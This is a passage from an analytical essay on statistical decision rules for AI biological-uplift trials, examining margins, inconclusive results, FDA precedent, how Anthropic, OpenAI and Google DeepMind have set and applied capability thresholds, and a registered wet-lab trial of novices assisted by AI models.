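With a strict rule and a trial of ordinary size, the usual verdict is "undetermined". Suppose 11 of the 55 control participants succeed in the 110-person trial. The developer can then rule out twofold uplift only if 11 or fewer participants succeed with the model, and can declare the threshold crossed only if 36 or more do. Any number from 12 to 35 leaves the verdict undetermined. The table gives the approximate probability of each verdict, assuming a true success rate of 20% in the control arm.

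| True risk ratio | Ruled out | Undetermined | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | Under 1% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 80% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 60% | 40% |

Even a model that provides no uplift has only a slightly better than even chance of passing the test. The action that the decision rule assigns to an "undetermined" result will therefore decide most cases, and it also affects how developers design their trials. A small, noisy trial serves them well if they may release an undetermined model with lighter safeguards, but they have a reason to pay for a larger one if they must apply stronger safeguards. A trial would need about 103 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out twofold uplift from a model that provides none.

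Drug regulators have tried a rule like this. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events with the rate in a control group. The next step depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio.

| Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
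| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | If the FDA approves the drug, run a further trial to show that the bound is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally, no further cardiovascular trial |

Under this rule, a company with too little data had to collect more. In the middle band, patients could get a promising drug while the company finished testing it. The FDA also kept some discretion, warning that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8.

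The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the rule. None of the completed trials had found a higher risk of ischaemic events, which result from a blocked blood supply, and some had found a lower one. The agency's advisers preferred to require further trials only when earlier studies of a drug showed signs of risk. The rule shows how expensive it can be to require proof of safety from every product, though it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody knew beforehand that the drugs would prove safe in this respect. A run of reassuring results would be a weaker reason to relax such a rule for AI, because the next model is likely to be more capable.

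A middle band could work for uplift too. If a result fell in that band, the developer might release the model to vetted users, or with stronger safeguards, while running a second trial. This would work only if the developer could later withdraw access or tighten the safeguards, so it would not suit a model that anyone can download.

### Who should set the margin

The same data can lead to different verdicts depending on the margin. The 110-person trial had an upper bound of 3.4. Its result is undetermined with a margin of 2 but rules out uplift with a margin of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift of concern. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a margin that is too small leaves the test with little power, while one that is too large makes a claim of equivalence meaningless.

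The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages researchers from setting or changing a margin after seeing the results, because they can hardly prove that the data didn't influence them. It also objects to choosing a margin to suit the size of trial that researchers can afford. If they can't run a trial large enough for a defensible margin, they should admit that they can't show what they hoped to. A developer that could recruit only 110 people would be in that position, and raising its margin from 2 to 4 would only hide the fact that its trial was too small.

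Statistics alone can't supply a defensible threshold. In drug trials, researchers can derive one kind of margin from how much better an established drug did than a placebo. A second kind depends on how much of that benefit doctors would be willing to lose. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, asked the FDA to drop the second kind as a requirement for showing that a drug works, calling the choice subjective and often poorly understood. Uplift researchers have no equivalent of the first kind, so they have to judge how much extra risk is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency expects companies to justify margins for safety in the same way.

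One way to make that judgement is to work backwards from harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year would attempt some kind of attack and that one in 1,000 attempts would succeed without the model. A model that doubled the success rate would add one successful attack every ten years, and a fivefold uplift would add four in the same period. Nobody knows the real inputs, and success at a laboratory task may not translate into success at an attack. But if the developer publishes its assumptions, critics can argue about them, which they can't do if it publishes only a threshold of "2" or "5".

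The people who would bear the risk have a better claim to decide what is acceptable than the company that profits from the release. Statisticians can say how large a trial a given margin requires, and biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists can say what an uplift would mean in practice. A government body could then approve the margin before the trial, much as the FDA agrees to trial designs. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes review the methods of uplift studies before data collection, and the margin could be part of that review. Until such a body has the authority, a developer could at least ask outsiders to propose a margin before they know how its model performs.

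Whoever sets the margin also has to specify the baseline it is measured against. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared shifting baselines to a boiling frog. If the control arm for each new model may use the previous one, three successive models could each raise success by a factor of 1.4 and stay below a margin of 2, even though together they would raise it by a factor of about 2.7. The developer could guard against this by comparing each model with both a fixed set of older tools and whatever people can use today.

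## How developers have stated and applied their thresholds

Since 2025 Anthropic has published numerical thresholds for several of its uplift trials, so outsiders can compare them with the company's conclusions. In May 2025 it had to choose safeguards for two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

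### A result just under the line

Anthropic's system card for the two models reports the bioweapons planning trial described earlier, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

| Arm | Average score | Ratio to the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic set two margins for the ratio. An uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It attributed both numbers to its own threat analysis but gave no calculation. Anthropic conceded that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. It used similar margins anyway and called this the conservative choice.

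The control arm averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the model arm would have given a ratio of only 4, below the upper margin of 5. The trial could therefore only clear a model or be inconclusive.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so on a literal reading it passed. But Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out needing ASL-3, and released Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

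A rough calculation supports both decisions. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, the lower and upper one-sided 95% bounds for Opus 4 are about 1.9 and 3.4. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about 4. Either way, Opus 4 would be "undetermined" under a rule based on confidence bounds. Sonnet 4's upper bound would be about 2.3 on the first assumption and just under 2.8 on the second, so it would pass.

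But Anthropic justified its decision by how close the estimate was to the margin, without defining "close". A developer with a result of 2.9 could use the same word to argue that its model had almost passed. Deloitte had also updated its scoring rubric since the Sonnet 3.7 trial. A new rubric can change the ratio, so setting a margin does little unless the developer also fixes the rubric.

### The other tests of Opus 4

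The trial was one of several tests. Anthropic divides most of its tests into two kinds. A *rule-out* test is one that any dangerous model should pass, so a model that fails it can't yet be dangerous in that way. A *rule-in* test is harder, and passing it is evidence that the model does have the dangerous capability. Anthropic reported these results among others:

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's interpretation |
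|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.64 | More concern about Opus 4; Sonnet 4 still below the rule-in threshold |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above | Saturated |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 | 17 | Well below, but the grading is unreliable |
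| Red teaming by biosecurity experts | None; the experts wrote a report | Substantially higher risk in some areas | Some improvement | Contributed to the overall judgement |

A test is *saturated* when models score so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic called the image test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts.

Opus 4 also exceeded the rule-in threshold on one of the two virology tasks. Anthropic said this increased its concern, but it still called the ASL-3 decision provisional and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

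### Were the thresholds set aside?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic stated a threshold for the image test, then declared the test uninformative after its models passed it. A threshold doesn't constrain a company that can drop the test whenever it dislikes the result.

Anthropic defends this as how a rule-out test should work. It is reassuring if a model fails, but a pass shows only that the developer needs a harder test, because many harmless models could know more virology than the average expert. Anthropic also discounted the reassuring result of the knowledge test and gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards, and a company looking for excuses would probably have done neither.

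I find the defence convincing for Opus 4 but less so for Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 4 also beat the experts on the image test. On both virology tasks, it scored between the two thresholds, a range in which Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic had other evidence, including the 1.70 ratio and Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7, but the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing and released the model in the meantime, saying it did not expect the results to change its decision.

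A decision rule could have covered this situation by classifying a model that passes a rule-out test as "undetermined" on that test, naming the next, harder test, and specifying the safeguards that apply until the developer has run it.

Six months later, Anthropic explained its approach more fully in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The thresholds for individual tests are reference points, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the evidence as a whole. No single result, even a pass on a rule-in test, therefore commits the company to a verdict.

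### Two expert trials and a stricter benchmark

The harder question for Opus 4.5 was whether it needed ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorate-level expertise to write a detailed laboratory protocol, with or without the model's help. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable.

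Anthropic wrote that it had "pre-registered" two thresholds, either of which would be an important signal of increasing capability: an average score more than twice the control arm's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures with the model. The passage gives no registry or date, so readers have to trust the company that it set the thresholds in advance. Anthropic also reserved the right to update the thresholds and didn't say what it would do if a model crossed one.

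The model narrowly missed both thresholds. The ratio was 1.97, and participants with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures. The ratio would have reached 2 if the control arm's average score had been half a percentage point lower. With 10 people in the model arm and 11 in the control arm, a difference that small is not meaningful.

In May, Opus 4's ratio was about 10% below its margin, and Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards. In November, Opus 4.5's ratio was about 1.5% below its margin, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. It admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked. A reasonable explanation is that Anthropic called the November thresholds highly conservative and had presented them as warning signs rather than as the limit of acceptable risk. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the published rules that the result closer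 to its margin would lead to the milder response.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Six people worked with the internet alone, ten with Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. Anthropic now said it would consider the result notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but the group averaged 4.3.

That result misses the new benchmark by a wide margin, but it would have met the one from November. Anthropic doesn't mention 4.5 or the earlier threshold for the ratio in the passage that introduces 1.8. It says it chose the benchmark because the task concerns a known, published protocol. It had also reclassified the trial as evidence about known weapons rather than about the higher threshold. Anthropic was already applying safeguards against help with known weapons, so the change probably made no difference to those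 safeguards.

Readers can spot the change only because the developer published the earlier system card. Publishing a card in effect registers thresholds for the next model, whether or not the developer intends it to. A developer could make this useful by listing every threshold that has changed since the last card, with the date and reason for each change.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, between the two trials. Under version 2, it had to determine which safety level each model required, so its system cards focused on whether tests ruled a threshold in or out. Under version 3, Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular risk reports. In its system cards, Anthropic now uses the term "benchmarks of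 notable capability" and uses "rule-in" and "rule-out" less often.

The new approach takes into account a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities, both of which affect its risk. It may also lead companies to reveal more, since they must explain their whole assessment instead of reporting a pass or a fail. But an overall assessment is harder to check against a prior commitment. A "notable" result has no fixed consequence, so a developer can acknowledge one without changing its plans.

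Anthropic dropped several other saturated tests from the Mythos Preview card but kept the image test, with the experts' 22.1% as the benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 57%. The test, which might once have shown that a model was safe, now provides modest evidence that safeguards are needed.

Version 3 also renames the two weapons thresholds. *CB-1* covers significantly helping people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. *CB-2* concerns novel weapons, and in April it covered significant help for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support.

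Anthropic set a numerical rule for one kind of evidence, expert ratings. More than a dozen experts tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview and rated its uplift from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Under the rule, a median of 2 or more was a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, were a signal of plausible CB-2 capability. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, so the ratings met the criterion for a CB-1 signal but not for a CB-2 signal.

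Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to such teams, simply by making them more productive. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the policy.

### Mythos 5 and the reworded threshold

By June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the policy had reached version 3.3 and its wording had changed. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

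The rewording matters for the verdict on Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the April definition of CB-2. Under the June definition, it concluded that the model did not reach the threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic had announced the problem and the meaning it intended two months earlier, which makes it less likely that it rewrote the threshold to fit Mythos 5. But outsiders can't tell what it already knew about the model when it settled the final wording.

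The human trials for Mythos 5 were small and varied, and Anthropic stated no numerical benchmark for them:

- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic scenario. Every plan had critical gaps.
- Seven chemists worked with the model and three with the internet alone. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group.
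- Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were not.

The crop exercise bears most directly on whether a model can replace a specialist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. If the model had made specialist knowledge irrelevant, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the model having closed the gap between generalists and specialists, but it is not evidence that generalists do better. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it.

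Anthropic weighed this against the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It also gave less weight to impressive results from short tests, because AI systems often do worse in real use. Both points are sensible, and Anthropic may well be right, but the second applies to almost any short trial. Without a rule written beforehand, readers can't tell how strong a result would have outweighed it.

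Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that it fell short of CB-2. The company still added new restrictions on advanced biology to Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. Vetted researchers could apply for fuller access.

### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic reran the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic again treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, concluded that it had not crossed CB-2, and kept the extra biology safeguards.

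Experts rated the model on the same scale as in April. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Anthropic noted that no expert had yet given any of its models a 4, so the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would have been the same under the April rule. Anthropic could easily have restated that rule in each card, which would have made its verdicts easier to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the verdict depends on too few experts.

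Anthropic also raised one automated threshold between the two cards. In June, it said that full success against all the screening methods on one of the test's ten biological targets would be of "high concern". In September, it required success on all ten. It also said it planned to retire the test because it doubted that the scores reflected real-world success. That may be a good reason to drop the test, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic raised the threshold.

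The latest release is Claude Mythos 5.2, from November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as the company's most capable for life sciences research and leaves the detailed safety results to the system card. The model scored 85% on a protein-design test, up from 79% for Mythos 5.1. If biological capability keeps rising, judging models against CB-2 will probably get harder.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

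OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published capability thresholds, but their frameworks describe them in words rather than as uplift ratios. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI sets indicator thresholds for its automated tests beforehand. If a model reaches one, OpenAI may investigate further, possibly with human trials. An internal advisory group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

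Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have handled uncertainty much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The following month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for weapons-related help, and added safeguards while continuing its assessment.

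All three developers have at some point treated uncertainty about a model's help to novices as a reason for stronger safeguards. A decision rule would specify this cautious default, but the developers reached it case by case. Anthropic has been less consistent on the higher threshold. It added no further level of safeguards for Opus 4.5, which came close to that threshold, but added some safeguards for Mythos 5.

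The table compares the main rules. A published framework is good evidence of when a developer chose its general threshold, but the numbers for individual trials usually first appear with the results.

| Trial or policy | Numerical rule | Stated in advance? | Evidence of the date | Action if undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | Implied | None given with the trial | None stated; Anthropic applied ASL-3 |
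| Opus 4 virology tasks | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | Implied | None given with the test | Additional evaluation |
| Opus 4.5 expert trial | Signal above 2 times, or below 4.5 critical failures | Yes, according to Anthropic | No registry or date given | None stated; ASL-3 stayed in place |
| Mythos Preview expert trial | Notable below 1.8 critical failures | Unclear | None; the previous card used 4.5 | None stated |
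| Mythos Preview expert ratings | CB-1 signal at a median of 2; CB-2 signal if a third give a 4 | Unclear | None for this trial; public since April 2026 for later ones | None stated |
| Mythos 5 human trials | None | Only the general threshold | Published policy, version 3.3 | None stated; Anthropic added biology safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 ratings and crop exercise | None restated | The rating scale | The scale appeared in the April 2026 card | None stated; Anthropic kept the added safeguards |
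| OpenAI's framework | No uplift ratio | The general threshold | Published in April 2025 | Case by case; precautionary for ChatGPT agent |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No uplift ratio | The general threshold | Published revision of September 2025 | Case by case; precautionary for Deep Think |

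## The 2025 wet-lab trial: a registered plan and its amendments

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial to find out whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The trial has a public registration, and the researchers disclosed the changes they made after registering it. Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, give no registry entry for the thresholds of its human trials.

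Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. They assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks without instruction: pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The primary outcome was success at cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

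The people who judged the results did not know who had used a model. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the design or analysis collected the samples. The team mixed samples from both arms before testing them. Because the arms worked in separate spaces, a staff member who recognised a participant could have learnt which arm that person was in. The codes and couriers were meant to stop staff from linking that person to a sample.

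### What the researchers fixed, and when

Before participants started work, Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registration service. They committed to the primary outcome, a one-sided test for improvement, and the exact times when they would draw the random numbers for assigning participants to arms.

Those numbers came from a public beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes a random string at regular intervals, such as once a minute. An independent statistician fed the strings for the registered times into a program that anyone can download. Nobody could know the strings beforehand. An auditor with the participant list could rerun the program to check that the researchers hadn't repeated the random assignment until they liked the result, which readers of most trials have to take on trust.

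Hong and colleagues registered the statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which arm. The primary estimand was the difference in success rates between the arms, counting everyone assigned to each, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

### Five changes

Hong and colleagues disclosed these changes, all of which they made before unblinding.

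| Change | When | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| An easier pipetting standard let people move on to later tasks | Day 2 | Allowed more attempts at the core tasks in both arms |
| The minimum yield for cloning fell from 5 to 1 micrograms | Before anyone submitted a cloning sample | Little, since no results existed |
| The model arm gained two new models | 7 and 18 August 2025 | Increased the help available late in the trial |
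| Fisher's exact test replaced the z-test | In the analysis plan | Raised the p-values |
| The yield needed for virus production fell to a fifth of the original | After the trial ended | Added successes, perhaps more in one arm than the other |

The cloning change looks harmless. The original yield was more than the kits could produce, and the researchers corrected it before they had any samples to judge.

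Participants had to pass the pipetting task before starting the others, and few were passing it in the first days. The original rule might have kept some beginners from ever attempting the core tasks. But relaxing it may have removed a small advantage for the model arm, which reached the full pipetting standard after a median of about two days, compared with three in the other arm.

Adding new models during the trial was arguably not a change to the plan, because Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment as the current models of three companies and did not control the release dates. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing mix of models, and a developer can't use it to work out the uplift from any one of them.

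The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when successes are rare, as they were on the primary outcome. The analysts presumably knew how few people had succeeded overall, but not how many had succeeded in each arm. Switching to Fisher's test made no difference to the conclusion for the primary outcome, where the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.64 and Fisher's test gives 0.76. The switch did matter for cell culture, discussed below.

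### The lowered bar for virus production

The last change needs the most scrutiny, because virus production was part of the primary outcome and the researchers already had the samples. They explain that they had given participants only small amounts of the necessary DNA, and that they reset the required yield to match what their own staff could achieve. This is a good reason, because if almost nobody could have reached the original yield, both arms would have scored close to zero and the trial could not have detected help from any model.

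The change also didn't favour anyone who hoped for a reassuring result, because the original threshold made a null result more likely. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

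The published counts suggest that the lowered bar for the final test may have helped the model arm more. The researchers had also registered a halfway mark for each task, and ten people in each arm reached the one for virus production. But 14 people with the models passed the final test under the lowered bar, compared with nine without them. At least four people in the model arm therefore passed without reaching the halfway mark. This is possible because the two tests measured different things, but it suggests that the lowered bar was lenient.

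If the blinding held, the researchers couldn't have known which arm would benefit from the change. But they report results only for the new criterion. They could also report how many people in each arm met the old criterion, which would show whether the change affected the comparison between arms. On the primary outcome, those counts could only be the same as the reported ones or lower.

### The registered result

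Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. Using pilot data, they had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm to succeed, in which case about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. After the trial, they recalculated the power using the control arm's actual success rate. They found about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect one of 3. (The *odds ratio* compares successes per failure. Here, those values correspond to raising success from 6.6% to about 12% and 17%.)

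Even these figures probably overstate the trial's power. By a rough calculation, Fisher's stricter test would have had about a one in four chance of detecting the smaller effect and a little over a one in two chance of detecting the larger. With five successes in the control arm, the model arm would have needed 13 to reach significance. At the success rate the researchers saw, a trial would need about 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 370 to have an 80% chance of ruling one out if the models made no difference.

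Outsiders had been too optimistic as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without the models and 27% with them. Virologists overestimated the most, at 30% and 40%, while people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments and similar exercises expected 8% and 16%. If even virologists misjudge how hard a task is for beginners, researchers need larger pilots before they fix a sample size.

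The trial rules out the effect it was designed to detect if that effect is stated as a difference, but not if it is stated as a ratio. The planned gain was 21.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. As a ratio, the planned effect was 2.15, which is inside the interval for the ratio. A developer that had promised to rule out "the effect we powered the trial for" could have argued that the trial did so or that it did not.

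### Cell culture, with and without the people who left

Enough people succeeded at cell culture, one of four secondary outcomes, to allow a useful comparison. With the models, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without them (55.3%). Whether this counts as significant uplift depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Everyone, using the z-test from the first registration | 0.04 |
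| Everyone, using Fisher's test from the analysis plan | 0.059 |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for four secondary outcomes | 0.24 |
| Only people who kept to the programme, using Fisher's test | 0.025 |

The change of test moved this result across the 5% significance threshold. Successes were not too rare for the z-test here, since 95 people had succeeded. An analyst who knew the arm assignments could have switched tests to hide an unwelcome finding, but these analysts registered the new test while they were still blinded. A more precise plan would have used Fisher's test only for outcomes with few successes.

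The last row of the table covers the *per-protocol set*, the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early. An independent committee of three decided who belonged in it without knowing which arm each person was in. In this set, 79.7% succeeded with the models and 62.5% without them, a ratio of 1.28, which is close to the 1.25 for everyone. The p-value is lower largely because few of the people left out had succeeded (two of 13 in the model arm and two of 12 in the control arm).

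Leaving people out also weakens the protection of random assignment, because participants decide whether to keep coming after they learn which tools they will have. The analysis plan had made the full set primary, so Hong and colleagues reported 0.059 as the main result and 0.025 as supporting evidence. Without the plan, a researcher who wanted to report uplift could have presented the per-protocol result as the main one.

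They were less restrained in their discussion, where they wrote that access to the models "did improve cell culture performance". The model arm also finished the task about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), though the plan had listed time as an exploratory measure. The models probably did help with cell culture, but the registered comparison of success rates narrowly missed significance and would have missed by much more with a correction for multiple outcomes.

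AI use in the control arm was a worry in earlier trials. In this one, four people in the control arm admitted using AI tools at least once, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

### Ruled out at 3, undetermined at 2

If a developer had used the primary outcome to reach a verdict on a capability threshold, the answer would have depended on the margin it chose and, slightly, on how much confidence it required. The published two-sided interval has an upper limit of 2.62. The one-sided 95% bound, calculated by the same method, is about 2.2.

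| Margin for the risk ratio | Using the two-sided interval | Using the one-sided bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 2.5 | Undetermined | Ruled out |
| 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Anthropic's margin of 2.8 for its 2025 planning trial would fall just on the reassuring side, although it applied to scores for written plans rather than laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues mention no margin for acceptable uplift in their paper. They call the study a superiority trial, and their sample-size calculation gives the effect they expected rather than the largest effect they would accept. A claim that the trial ruled out a worrying uplift would need a margin from the registered appendix or analysis plan, both of which the paper links to. Otherwise, the claim would rely on a margin chosen after the results were known.

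The verdict on a threefold uplift is also fragile. If one more person in the model arm had completed the core tasks, each arm would have had five successes, and the upper limit of the two-sided interval would have risen to about 3.1. The verdict would then have been undetermined.

### The pooled estimate

Because the primary outcome had so few successes, Hong and colleagues added a post hoc analysis. They combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses data from the other tasks to inform each task's estimate. They fitted four versions and chose the one that best predicted held-out data.

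The chosen version gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% *credible interval* (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. It puts the probability of some uplift at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task happens to equal the limit for the primary outcome, so the two are easy to confuse. Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift per task is probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6-fold. That is a fair reading of the model, but the limit applies to a single task, and gains can compound over a whole project. A ratio of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks suggests that gains didn't compound this way in the trial.

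Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that more people completed the step in the model arm than in the other arm for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not separate tests. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a small early lead shows up again in later steps. The result also depended on the choice of steps. Ten people in each arm reached the registered halfway mark for virus production, but the new breakdown used a lower mark for that stage, on which the model arm was ahead.

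A later reanalysis shows how much can depend on how researchers code a single step. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the original coding, 56 people in the model arm had requested the correct materials for cloning, but many of them had requested several options, including the correct ones. Only 33 used the correct materials in their final attempt, and 29 of those had also picked a workable method.

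Twelve people went on to succeed. If they are counted out of 56, the success rate is 21%, which would suggest that most beginners failed because they lacked practical skill. If they are counted out of 29, the rate is 41%, and bad advice from the models explains more of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. Their recoding does not change the registered result, because nobody disputes who completed the core tasks.

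### How people summarised the result

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is stronger than the primary result allows, because the interval includes a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would surely be substantial. They are more careful later in the paper, where they acknowledge that the low success rates limit what the trial can show and warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

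In its summary for general readers, Active Site gives the success rates of 5% and 7%, notes that the confidence intervals are wide, and puts the uplift for an average novice between 0.69 and 2.4. That range matches the post hoc model's interval for the core tasks, though a reader would naturally take it for the uncertainty around the two percentages. The registered interval is much wider, at 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site also reports that the model arm did better at 16 of 17 steps, a count that probably covers only the core tasks.

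Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, published a personal assessment with METR, which evaluates AI models. He accurately described the main result as no significant effect on completing the core tasks, and said it had led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He added that trials like this might underestimate what models can do for people who learn to use them well. For instance, two in five people in the model arm never uploaded an image, though the models could have commented on photographs of their work.

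Other people's summaries introduced further errors. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The 1.42 is an estimate of success at a whole task, and Hong and colleagues analysed progress through the steps separately.

Forum critics mostly accepted the statistics but objected to the choice of participants. People with some training can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may benefit long before beginners do. If so, a threshold that depends on novices would give a late warning. Others replied that novices vastly outnumber experts, so even a small uplift among novices could be more dangerous. The trial included no experts, so it can't settle this disagreement.

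Parry and colleagues measured how the result affected forecasters' estimates of the risk. Before seeing it, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Such a small shift seems appropriate for a trial with nine successes.

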